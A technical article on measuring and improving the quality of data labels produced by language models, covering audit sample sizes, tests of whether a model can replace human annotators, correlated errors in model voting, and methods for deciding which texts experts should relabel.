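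These errors could distort research that compares age groups, because anyone using unchecked labels could mistake the model's errors for a difference between the speakers. The two human annotators agreed best on young adults' stories, with a kappa of 0.91, while the local model's agreement with them fell from 0.61 on children's stories to 0.37 on young adults'. The sample included only three young adults, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

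Privacy may still justify a local model, since the three larger models ran on outside servers. Researchers who can't send recordings or transcripts away would have to spend more time checking the local model's annotations. They could also train the model, as the radiology studies did. But the small model in Bonn caught up after training on thousands of labelled reports, and this whole corpus has only 414 stories.

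### Labelling a hundred million words

Price matters much more when a linguist wants to label every word in a large corpus. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on nine tasks in modern and historical English. The average price of one label, including everything the model reads and writes to produce it, ranged from $0.00002 with Jev-1.13.0 to $0.28 with GPT-5.4-pro.

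One of the tasks is lemmatisation, which assigns each word its dictionary form, such as "go" for "went". For a corpus of 100 million words, Tichý and colleagues estimate a cost of about $500 with Jev and $28 million with GPT-5.4-pro. At their average price for Jev, the cost would be $2,000, and GPT-5.4-pro would still cost 14,000 times as much. No project would pay $28 million, so it matters which tasks a cheap model can handle.

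| Task | Best accuracy | Smaller or cheaper models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying Middle English nouns despite varied spelling | over 99% | over 95% for all models but one |
| Classifying clauses such as "Speaking to reporters, …" | 98% | over 90% (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| Tagging parts of speech in 18th-century letters | 97% | about 2.5 points lower (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| Deciding whether a film review is positive | 95.3% | 92.3% (GPT-5.4-mini) |
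| Correcting learners' prepositions | 93.6% | 87.3% (Jev-1.13.0) |
| Deciding whether an Old English noun is singular or plural | 98% | 61% (Qwen3.8-27B) |

The number of possible labels is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a small model. Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a good home computer, tagged parts of speech nearly as accurately as the best model, even with 139 tags to choose from. It did little better than guessing on Old English nouns, where it had only two options. The researchers had chosen these nouns for their ambiguous endings. "Handa", for example, can mean one hand or several, depending on the sentence.

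More expensive models didn't always produce better labels. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the largest Claude and GPT models, were so expensive that Tichý and colleagues ran them on only one task, classifying uses of "like" in conversation. Both did worse than the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash. The best models reached about 95% on this task, and expert annotators reached 98%. A Gemini Flash model also had the best score for lemmatising Old English, at 98.7%.

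Checking answers against a dictionary improved the lemmatisation at little cost. If an answer wasn't in the dictionary, a program sent the model a list of similar entries to choose from. This raised accuracy in all 13 runs, by a median of 6.5 points. Qwen3.8-27B gained 12.7 points but still ranked last. The program corrected 2,715 wrong answers and changed 220 right ones to wrong ones. It can't catch an answer that is in the dictionary but wrong in context.

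Some failures are errors of answer format rather than of language. Most models scored above 97% at modernising old spellings, but gpt-oss-120b scored 32% because it often answered with a category such as "no_change" instead of the spelling itself. Reading a few dozen outputs before labelling a whole corpus would reveal this kind of error.

At the highest accuracies, flaws in the human reference labels make a model's score less reliable. The best run on the clause task differed from the human labels on 6 of 318 items. When Tichý and colleagues rechecked the human labels, they found two mistakes and another 15 that were debatable.

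## Checking labels against human annotators

The plainest way to measure a weak annotator's error rate is an audit, in which experts label a random sample of the corpus and count how often the annotator's labels differ from theirs. The number of items they need is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected error rate, m is the acceptable margin on either side, and 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%. Placing an error rate of 10% within two points takes about 860 items. Placing it within one point takes four times as many. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so 860 items are as informative about a billion documents as about a hundred thousand.

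*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label language models' answers as right or wrong, then trained a classifier on those labels to predict whether an answer will be right. Master's students, paid €16 an hour, checked a test set of 1,000 answers and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 91% to 95% of them, depending on where the questions came from. For an error rate of 9%, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

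The developer must not have used the sample to improve the annotator's instructions. Revising the instructions to fix mistakes in a sample lowers the error rate more in that sample than in the rest of the corpus. In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.6 Flash match phrases in car adverts to the features in each car's catalogue. They developed its instructions on the same 1,301 records they used to compare it with people, so the comparison may overstate its accuracy.

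The experts also have to work without seeing the model's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 on a subjective task when the reference labels came from people working unaided. Models looked significantly better when the reference labels came from people who had reviewed a model's suggestions.

The experts should read the errors as well as count them. In the earlier example of an annotator that mislabels most table pages, a sample of 860 would contain about 50 errors, about 34 of them on table pages, so an expert reading them would soon notice that most involve tables.

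### Rare classes

If a class makes up 0.5% of the corpus, 1,000 random items contain about five members of it. An annotator that finds four of the five has a measured recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to over 99%. Agreement scores are also unreliable for rare classes. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) recorded how research papers describe their annotators, and agreement on whether a paper gave the annotators' political orientation was perfect because none of the papers in the check did.

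The usual remedy is to sample by predicted class, so that experts see more documents that are likely to belong to the class. The table shows a hypothetical audit of a million documents, 5,000 of which belong to the class. Near misses are documents that the annotator scored just below its threshold.

| Group | Documents | Labelled by experts | In the class | Scaled up to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
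| Selected | 4,000 | 200 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Near misses | 46,000 | 600 | 24 | 1,840 |
| Everything else | 950,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Each expert label must be weighted by the number of documents it represents, which is 20 for the selected documents and about 77 for the near misses. Recall is then 3,000 / (3,000 + 1,840), or 62%, close to the true 60%. Without the weights, it would be 150 / (150 + 24), or 86%.

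*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes this kind of sampling for harmful comments, points out that a poor classifier cannot bias the result, because people make the final decision in every group. It only makes the estimate less precise. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of an accuracy estimate from such a sample as the sum over all groups of

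(group's share of the corpus)² × variance of the estimate within the group

so large groups with mixed contents deserve the most labels.

The last row is the weak point of the recall estimate. A single missed document among those 200 would have represented 4,750 others and cut the estimate to 31%. Finding none is compatible with as many as 14,000 missed documents in the group. To show with 95% confidence that the group holds fewer than 1,000, experts would have to label about 2,850 documents and find none. The Essential-Web project's domain recall check uses hand-picked websites, which avoids this extra labelling but covers only pages that are easy to recognise.

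Recall is much easier to measure when the class is less rare. The Reserve Bank of Australia wanted to check a small language model that picks out paragraphs about wages, which make up around 7% of its notes on meetings with businesses. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation with 600 labels. Drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, instead of 600 at random, cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. The paper calls these figures variances, but their size fits standard deviations. If they are standard deviations, a random sample would need about six times as many labels to achieve the same spread.

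In the bank's real audit, the model had a recall of 73% and a precision of 96%, while a plain list of keywords had a recall of 97% and a precision of 89%. The bank calculated an F1 score in each band and averaged the scores, but F1 means little in a band with almost no relevant paragraphs. It is sounder to scale up the counts first, as in the table, and calculate precision and recall from the totals. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) warns that even this method is slightly biased, because it divides one uncertain number by another.

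### The alternative annotator test

An error rate doesn't tell the developer whether another person would have done better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned that question into a test with a yes-or-no answer. At least three people and the model label the same random items, usually 50 to 100. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave one person out.
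2. On each item, count how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out. Whichever has more agreement wins the item, and equal counts are a tie.
3. Subtract the share of items the model won from the share the person won. The result is the person's lead.
4. Check with a t-test that the lead is below a set margin by more than chance would explain. The margin allows for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
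5. Do the same for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo, all trained annotators, label 100 reviews as positive or negative.

| Left out | Model wins | Person wins | Ties | Person's lead | Model succeeds (margin 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 12 | 78 | 0.02 | yes |
| Ben | 14 | 12 | 74 | −0.02 | yes |
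| Cleo | 1 | 12 | 87 | 0.11 | no |

Ana did slightly better than the model, but her lead is far enough below the 0.15 margin that chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.003). Cleo's lead is also below the margin, but only by 0.04, which could easily be luck (p = 0.13). The model succeeds against two of the three annotators and passes.

The person beats the model on 12 items in every row because, with only two possible labels, this can happen only where all three people agree and the model differs. The model that passed therefore disagreed with all three people on 12% of the reviews.

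Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, giving them plain instructions and no worked examples. Two of the models could not read images, so the researchers left them out of the last two tasks.

| Task | People | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How two words are related (16 types) | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
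| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| How news articles frame climate change | 4 trained annotators | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
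| Features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 trained annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Describing abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

With four worked examples in the prompt, two models also passed on summaries, so only the chatbot comparison defeated them all.

The margin strongly affects these results. At margins below 0.05, every model failed on almost every dataset, and at margins above 0.3, nearly all of them passed. A developer should therefore fix the margin before seeing the labels.

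Skewed labels can also make the test too easy to pass. On one measure of summary quality, the experts gave 89% of summaries the top score of 5. An annotator that always answered 5 would tie on most items and pass, though a student model could learn nothing from its labels. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

Trying many models and prompts on one sample also raises the chance that one passes by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to 103 criteria for grading students' answers. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of the criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 combinations did. Some of these may have passed by luck, since each criterion had about 56 attempts. It is safer to choose the best combination on one sample and test it on another.

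### Mixed panels instead of shared annotators

The alternative annotator test runs a separate t-test for each person, so each person has to label enough items to support one, and those items have to overlap with other people's. Crowdsourcing seldom meets these requirements. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs of texts each, which left the individual tests too weak to be useful.

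*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed this requirement by testing a whole panel at once. Each item needs at least three human labels, but it doesn't matter who gave them. Several hundred times, the procedure draws a random set of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. In each draw, it measures agreement among the three labels with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per item with the model's and measures agreement again. The model passes if agreement stays within a margin in at least 95% of the draws.

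The margin for a panel of three is

0.1 × (1 − agreement among people)

The test allows a smaller drop in agreement where the right answer is clearer. If human annotators agree at 0.60, the mixed panel's agreement can fall to 0.56 and still pass, but if they agree at 0.90, it can fall only to 0.89.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated annotators whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the models that were better than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. They then ran 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Those that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110.

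Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. All eleven models passed on restaurant reviews. On a dataset about loneliness, where human annotators agreed at 0.90, every model failed with the default prompt, and even the best one lowered agreement to 0.61.

One image dataset came with independent correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

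A model can pass the test against a whole panel of annotators and still fit some of them poorly. Four models passed the test on a dataset of judgements about the safety of chatbot conversations. When Omar and colleagues repeated it within each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx annotators.

### Ambiguous items and the model's own mistakes

Disagreement between human annotators limits how well any model can score against their labels. If two people each mislabel 15% of yes-or-no items, independently of each other, they agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them. A perfect model would agree with either person on only 85%, so a developer who required 95% agreement would reject it.

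*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with trained coders and crowdworkers, and found that the models disagreed with people mostly on texts where people also disagreed with one another. Some of these mismatches may occur because the rubric allows two answers, rather than because either label is a mistake.

In January 2026, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, proposed a way to divide a model's errors into those caused by ambiguous items and those caused by the model. It applies to graded scales and starts from an agreed set of reference labels. Two people who had no part in making those labels score 40 items, using the same instructions as the model. The method then counts how often the people and the model miss the reference label by one step, which suggests a blurred boundary,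 and by two or more, which suggests a misunderstanding of the scale. For each size of miss, it attributes this share of the items to ambiguity:

model's error rate × people's error rate / (people's error rate + model's error rate)

If human annotators are off by one step on 10% of items and the model is off by one step on 30%, ambiguity accounts for 7.5 of the model's 30 percentage points, and the model's own errors account for the other 22.5.

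Xu and colleagues tested this on four education tasks, such as grading the grammar of sentences written by language learners. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with the much newer GPT-5, the errors attributed to the model fell, but those attributed to ambiguity changed by less than a point. They conclude that better models and prompts cannot remove the errors caused by ambiguity.

The formula produces much of that stability by itself. If the model's error rate in the example fell from 30% to 20%, the part attributed to ambiguity would fall only from 7.5 to 6.7 points, regardless of which labels had improved. This is because the method uses only overall error rates, not whether the people and the model mislabeled the same items. An item-by-item comparison would be better evidence, and the same 40 items would be enough for a rough comparison. The fresh human labels are still useful, because a model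 that makes three times as many errors as the people has room to improve.

Low agreement among human annotators can explain a model's low score, but it doesn't make the labels any better. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), models had an average F1 of 0.31 on ritual features that people agreed on poorly. But they reached only 0.57 on whether a ritual included singing, where people agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92), so ambiguity cannot explain those errors.

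When human annotators agree too little, the better response is often to fix the rubric. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, concludes that neither its human labels nor its machine labels were reliable enough to train a classifier. Its annotators had no instructions on whether to count opinions that a sentence only implies. A model could match people on such a task and still be useless. Omar and colleagues found that even random answers can pass their test when human agreement is below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

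### Correcting a total but not the labels

Sometimes a developer wants only a total, such as the share of a corpus that is about medicine. A small human-labelled sample can then correct the annotator's bias. The method, prediction-powered inference, adds the average error in the sample to the annotator's average over the rest of the corpus:

corrected share = annotator's share in the corpus + (people's share in the sample − annotator's share in the sample)

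Suppose the model marks 20% of a million pages as medical. In a random sample of 1,000 pages from the million, the model marks 19.5% as medical and people mark 15%. The corrected share for all million pages is 20 + (15 − 19.5) = 15.5%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version, which multiplies the annotator's figures by a constant so that a poor annotator has less influence on the estimate. The estimate is unbiased even if the annotator is biased. With the best constant and a very large corpus, its variance is 1 − ρ² times that of an estimate from the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the annotator's labels and the human labels. At a correlation of 0.8, combining the 1,000 human labels with the annotator's gives the same precision as about 2,800 human labels alone. At 0.3, the equivalent is about 1,100. *Do More Predictions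 Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal gain on chatbot comparisons, where the two sets of labels were weakly correlated.

Other work helps researchers plan the sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates how many human labels a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. It also warns that treating a model's labels as observations produces too many false discoveries. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets researchers watch the estimate as labels arrive and stop once it is precise enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

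The correction doesn't change the labels themselves. In the example, the developer learns that about 45,000 too many pages are labeled "medical", but not which ones. The million labels would still contain the same mistakes when used to train a student model. The correction would also be the same whether those mistakes were random or systematic.

### Parity with people and fitness for training

A pass on any of these tests shows parity: the model's labels agree with people's about as well as another person's would. That agreement can still be low. In the alternative annotator test, GPT-4o passed on the relations between words though it matched the majority vote on only 38% of items, because the crowdworkers agreed with one another on only 33%. It failed on the chatbot comparison, where it matched the majority 68% of the time.

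The tests also cannot detect mistakes that people and the model share, as Omar and colleagues point out. Nor do they show whether errors are concentrated in one kind of text. The result would be the same whether the 12 reviews on which the model contradicted Ana, Ben and Cleo had nothing in common or were all sarcastic.

The car adverts show that a student model can do poorly even when its annotator has matched people. Ventirozos and colleagues let Gemini label alone only after checking that it agreed with people (a kappa of 0.68) at least as well as people agreed with one another (0.64). They didn't run a formal replacement test, and the human figure is based on only 108 records. But two models from other companies each checked about 1,400 of Gemini's links and rejected only around 2%, though neither looked for links that Gemini had missed.

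The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter student model, Qwen3.5-4B, on Gemini's labels alone. It reached an F1 score of 55.2 on adverts that people had labelled, while Gemini's own labels scored 70.2. Gemini's task was easier because people had already marked the phrases and it only had to link them, whereas the student had to find them too. The human labels were also at fault in about a third of the disagreements the researchers examined. There was no student trained on the same number of human labels for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall Gemini's errors caused. The kappa of 0.68 was calculated from Gemini's links, so it doesn't depend on the student's score.

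An annotator can also fail a test of parity and still be fit for training. The annotator in the earlier example gives scores that are all one point too high but still pick out the right top tenth. If three careful people seldom differ by more than half a point, their scores are nearly always closer to each other's than to the model's, so the model fails. Gemma-3-27B was a similar case in the JQL project, where it was a useful teacher although its exact scores matched people's relatively poorly.

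For such cases, Calderon and colleagues suggest replacing the scores with ranks before running the test. The annotator that scores a point too high would then pass. It would also pass if the rubric described the wrong pages, as the revised education rubric for FinePDFs seems to have done, and only a training ablation would reveal the problem with the rubric.

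## Dividing a budget between cheap and expert labels

A developer with a fixed budget can buy one cheap label for each of many texts, several cheap labels for each of fewer texts, cheap labels plus a better annotator's labels for the hard cases, or a few expert labels alone. Suppose the budget is $1,000, a cheap label costs $0.002 and is wrong 20% of the time, and an expert label costs $1 and is always right. In the third row of the table, the expert relabels the hardest tenth of the texts, where half of the cheap labels are wrong.

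| How to spend $1,000 | Texts labelled | Labels wrong | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap label per text | 500,000 | 20% | 180,000 |
| Three cheap labels per text, with a majority vote | 167,000 | 10.4% | 105,000 |
| One cheap label per text, with an expert for the hardest tenth | 9,800 | 15% | 4,800 |
| Expert labels only | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |

The last column uses the earlier formula for random errors in two classes. By that formula, one text with three votes is worth 0.63 of a correct label, while three texts with one label each are worth 1.08 correct labels in total. A developer training a model therefore gains more from using cheap labels on new texts than on repeat votes.

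This ranking assumes that the supply of texts is unlimited and that the cheap model's errors are random. If the developer has only 10,000 texts, labelling them all once with the cheap model costs $20, which leaves $980 to spend on expert labels for about a tenth of them. Expert labels are also more useful when the cheap model's errors are systematic, or when each individual label matters, as in a test set or a patient's record.

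### Several cheap labels per text

Three annotators produce a wrong majority on a yes-or-no question when at least two of them are wrong. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If each annotator mislabels 20% of the texts and their errors are independent, the majority vote of five annotators is wrong 5.8% of the time. Adding annotators doesn't help if they all err on the same texts, because the majority is then still wrong 20% of the time.

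Real annotators share some errors and make others independently. Suppose a tenth of the texts mislead all three annotators, and each annotator also errs independently on one in nine of the rest, so that each mislabels 20% of the texts in total. The majority vote is then wrong on 13.1% of the texts. Voting cuts the independent errors from 10 percentage points to about 3 but leaves the shared errors untouched. A student model with enough data could average out the independent errors anyway.

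Language models share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

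Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies.

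Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. This can't explain all of them, because the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency among more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so voting may improve labels less when the annotators are more accurate.

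Repeated runs of one model, like Gemma's on the restaurant reviews, offer even less protection. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers to each question and found that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. In one set of results on hard science questions, models gave mostly the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in nearly half of those cases.

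Voting is still useful to a developer who doesn't know which model is best. Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the vote gained 4.5 points over a model picked at random. But a small audit sample could identify one of the better models, and the developer would then pay for one label per text instead of nine.

### Weighting the annotators

A majority vote gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method corrects for this without reference labels. It starts by treating the majority answers as correct and uses them to estimate how often each annotator mistakes each class for each of the others. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probable label of every text, giving more reliable annotators more weight. It repeats both steps with the updated labels until the estimates stop changing.

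Suppose the method estimates that annotator A is wrong 5% of the time and that B and C are each wrong 30% of the time. A labels a review as positive, and B and C label it as negative. If both classes are equally common, the odds in favour of "positive" are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70)² = 3.5

which makes "positive" 78% likely, although it lost the vote.

The calculation assumes that B and C err independently. If they are closely related models, they will agree often, and the method will wrongly treat that agreement as evidence of accuracy. The table shows the result for Kohli's nine models. The second dataset contains the same kind of question as the first. The task in the third is to choose the more plausible of two explanations, and the task in the fourth is to choose the better of two chatbot answers.

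| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single model | Predicted for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Weighting barely changed the outcome, and on MNLI it made the labels slightly worse. It should help more when the annotators differ widely in quality and make different mistakes, as crowdworkers do.

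Dawid-Skene also needs several labels per text. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this by estimating each annotator's reliability while the downstream model trains. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

β × (model's probability for the label) + (1 − β) / (number of classes)

Training adjusts β, each annotator's reliability, together with the model. An annotator whose labels keep contradicting what the model has learned from the others gets a low β and little influence. On three datasets labelled by crowdworkers, this method beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average, with Dawid-Skene among the alternatives where possible. Ghiasvand and colleagues had selected the most and least reliable workers from each dataset, which favours a method that distinguishes between them. They did not test the method on labels from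 several language models.

### Sending doubtful texts to a better annotator

Disagreement between cheap annotators can also show which examples to spend more on. The agreement filter for mathematical reasoning discarded solutions on which two methods disagreed, but a developer can instead pay a better annotator to label them.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator*, tested this on short texts such as tweets. Three small classifiers with 67 to 125 million parameters label each text. If they agree closely enough, their label is kept, and otherwise a large language model labels the text. After every 2,000 texts labelled by the large model, the three classifiers are trained on its labels before labelling continues. The table gives average accuracy over three datasets for each task.

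| Task | Best small model alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | Small models, then GPT-3.5 Turbo | Texts sent to GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.7% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 26% |
| Toxicity | 63.8% | 71.4% | 77.6% | 39% |

The combination did much better than either kind of model alone on toxicity, but on sentiment it hardly improved on the best small model, so the large model's labels added little. Some of the differences may be due to chance. On one dataset, retraining the classifiers after every 1,000 or 3,000 reviewed texts instead of 2,000 lowered accuracy by about five points, and there is no obvious reason why 2,000 should be so much better than both.

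In a separate test on 1,000 texts, the method cut the cost of using GPT-3.5 Turbo by 74%, but only from 4.8 cents to 1.3. With GPT-4, the cost fell from $2.75 to $0.75. Routing texts between two models is therefore worthwhile only if the better model is expensive or the corpus is very large.

When people reviewed the doubtful texts, accuracy rose to 81.8% on sentiment and 88.3% on toxicity. If the reviewers' labels were correct, nearly all the remaining errors were on texts where the small models had agreed, which no reviewer would have seen.

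### Choosing the threshold from a sample

A developer who sends uncertain texts to experts has to decide how uncertain is too uncertain. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, choose the threshold so that the finished dataset's error rate will probably stay below a set limit. The developer picks the limit, say 5%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, also 5% here. The procedure is then as follows:

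1. The cheap model labels every text and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample.
3. For each possible threshold, the developer uses the sample to estimate what share of the whole collection would stay wrong if the cheap labels below that threshold were kept. The developer then adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper limit.
4. Starting from the most certain labels, the developer raises the threshold until the upper limit passes 5%.
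5. Experts label every text at or above that threshold, and the cheap labels stand for the rest.

In an invented example, a model labels 10,000 texts, which fall into four groups by uncertainty. Experts label a random 1,000.

| Model's uncertainty | Texts | Wrong in the sample | Share of the collection wrong, up to this group | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4,000 | 8 of 400 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
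| Low | 3,000 | 24 of 300 | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| High | 2,000 | 40 of 200 | 7.2% | 8.5% |
| Very high | 1,000 | 45 of 100 | 11.7% | 13.4% |

The upper limit is p + 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) / 1,000), where p is the share in the column before it. The limit rises above 5% in the third group, so the first two groups keep the model's labels and experts label the other 3,000 texts. The 1,000-text sample already includes expert labels for 300 of these, so experts label 2,700 more, for a total of 3,700 instead of 10,000. About 3% of the finished labels will be wrong. Scoring each text separately instead of using four groups could put the threshold partway through the third group and save slightly more expert labelling.

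Trying many thresholds on one sample doesn't raise the risk of a lucky result here, as it normally would, because the share of wrong labels can only grow as the threshold rises. The procedure fails only if the upper limit is too low at the first threshold where the true share exceeds 5%.

Candès and colleagues tested the procedure on three sets of news texts that experts had already labelled. They prompted GPT-4o to output its confidence in each answer. They ran the procedure 1,000 times per dataset, and the table gives the error rate that only 5% of the runs exceeded. For comparison, it also shows results for a fixed rule that sends a text to experts when the model's stated uncertainty is at least 10%.

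| Task | Error of GPT-4o alone | Expert labels saved | Error rate | Saved by the fixed rule | Error of the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 50.4% | 7.1% |

Errors under the fixed rule exceeded the 5% limit on two of the three tasks. The rule did better than the procedure on political leaning, but a developer could not have known that without checking a sample. A stricter rule with a 5% cut-off kept errors below about 1% on all three tasks but saved less than 3% of the expert labels on misinformation.

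Savings of 14% to 28% are modest, partly because GPT-4o made many more errors than the model in the invented example. An image classifier saved 60% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On political leaning, GPT-4o alone saved 14% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, but the saving rose to 42% when Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between the two models' answers. Training the router also produced new uncertainty scores, so the second model may account for only part of the increase.

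The guarantee covers agreement with the experts, so the labels can repeat the experts' mistakes. It also applies to a finite collection that experts could in principle label. If the developer needs expert labels for 72% of a billion pages, experts would still have to label 720 million pages, which is impractical despite the 28% saving.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Confidence scores help only if wrong labels tend to have low confidence. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 texts are sarcastic, and the model mislabels all of them with its highest confidence. The share of wrong labels passes 5% almost at once, so experts have to label nearly everything, which keeps errors within the limit but saves almost no money.

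If only 300 texts are sarcastic, the result may be worse for a downstream model. The errors on these texts make up 3% of the collection, which is within the limit, so experts may never correct any outside the sample. The finished dataset would have an acceptable error rate, but a student model trained on it would learn to mislabel sarcasm, as in the earlier example of the table pages.

Candès and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They sort the texts into groups, use a small expert-labelled sample to compare the model's stated uncertainty with its real error rate in each group, and adjust the uncertainty scores by the difference. Grouping news articles by their publishers' political leaning raised the saving from 13.7% to 16.7%. This works only if the developer's groups match the kinds of text for which the model's stated uncertainty is wrong. A developer who hasn't thought of sarcasm has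 to discover that it is a problem by reading the errors in an audit sample.

Another remedy is to add annotators that make different kinds of mistakes, such as ordinary programs.

### Labelling programs and the Explosion workflow

A language model can write a program that labels texts instead of labelling them itself. To find complaints about refunds, the program might look for "money back" near a word such as "never" or "still". In *The ALCHEmist*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported that this cut labelling costs by a factor of about 500 across their datasets. Performance was comparable to direct labelling or better, with an average improvement of 12.9%.

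Labels from language models have since become much cheaper, which weakens the case for using such programs on small corpora. But a person can still read and correct the programs' rules, and running the programs on another million texts costs almost nothing. The programs make systematic errors, but these often differ from a language model's.

*Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP* (Honnibal, 2026) describes a workflow from the company Explosion that combines rules of this kind with small models and people to label entities such as names and products. Explosion sells annotation tools, including Ellf, the platform built to run this workflow, so the results also serve as advertising. Ellf is free for people working alone and costs teams at least $190 per developer per month.

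Three to five open models first mark the entities in every text. A version of the Dawid-Skene method combines their answers and gives each marked phrase a label and a probability. A coding assistant such as Claude Code then writes rules and lists of terms, which serve as another annotator. People answer yes-or-no questions about some of the phrases, the software recalculates the consensus, and people decide any labels that are still uncertain.

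Honnibal tested this on two small collections. The task was to mark tools and technologies in posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, and people, organisations, products and places in news text.

| Stage | Result compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Models and rules combined | Equal on one task, better on the other | One twenty-fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's running cost |
| After human review of the most uncertain examples | 50% to 60% fewer errors on both tasks | Another 10 to 20 minutes of a person's time |

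Dawid-Skene seems to have helped more here than in Kohli's experiment, likely in part because the rules and the people make different mistakes from the models. Honnibal also notes that the method gives mixed results without reliable labels to anchor it, and recommends making some, which takes little time with good software.

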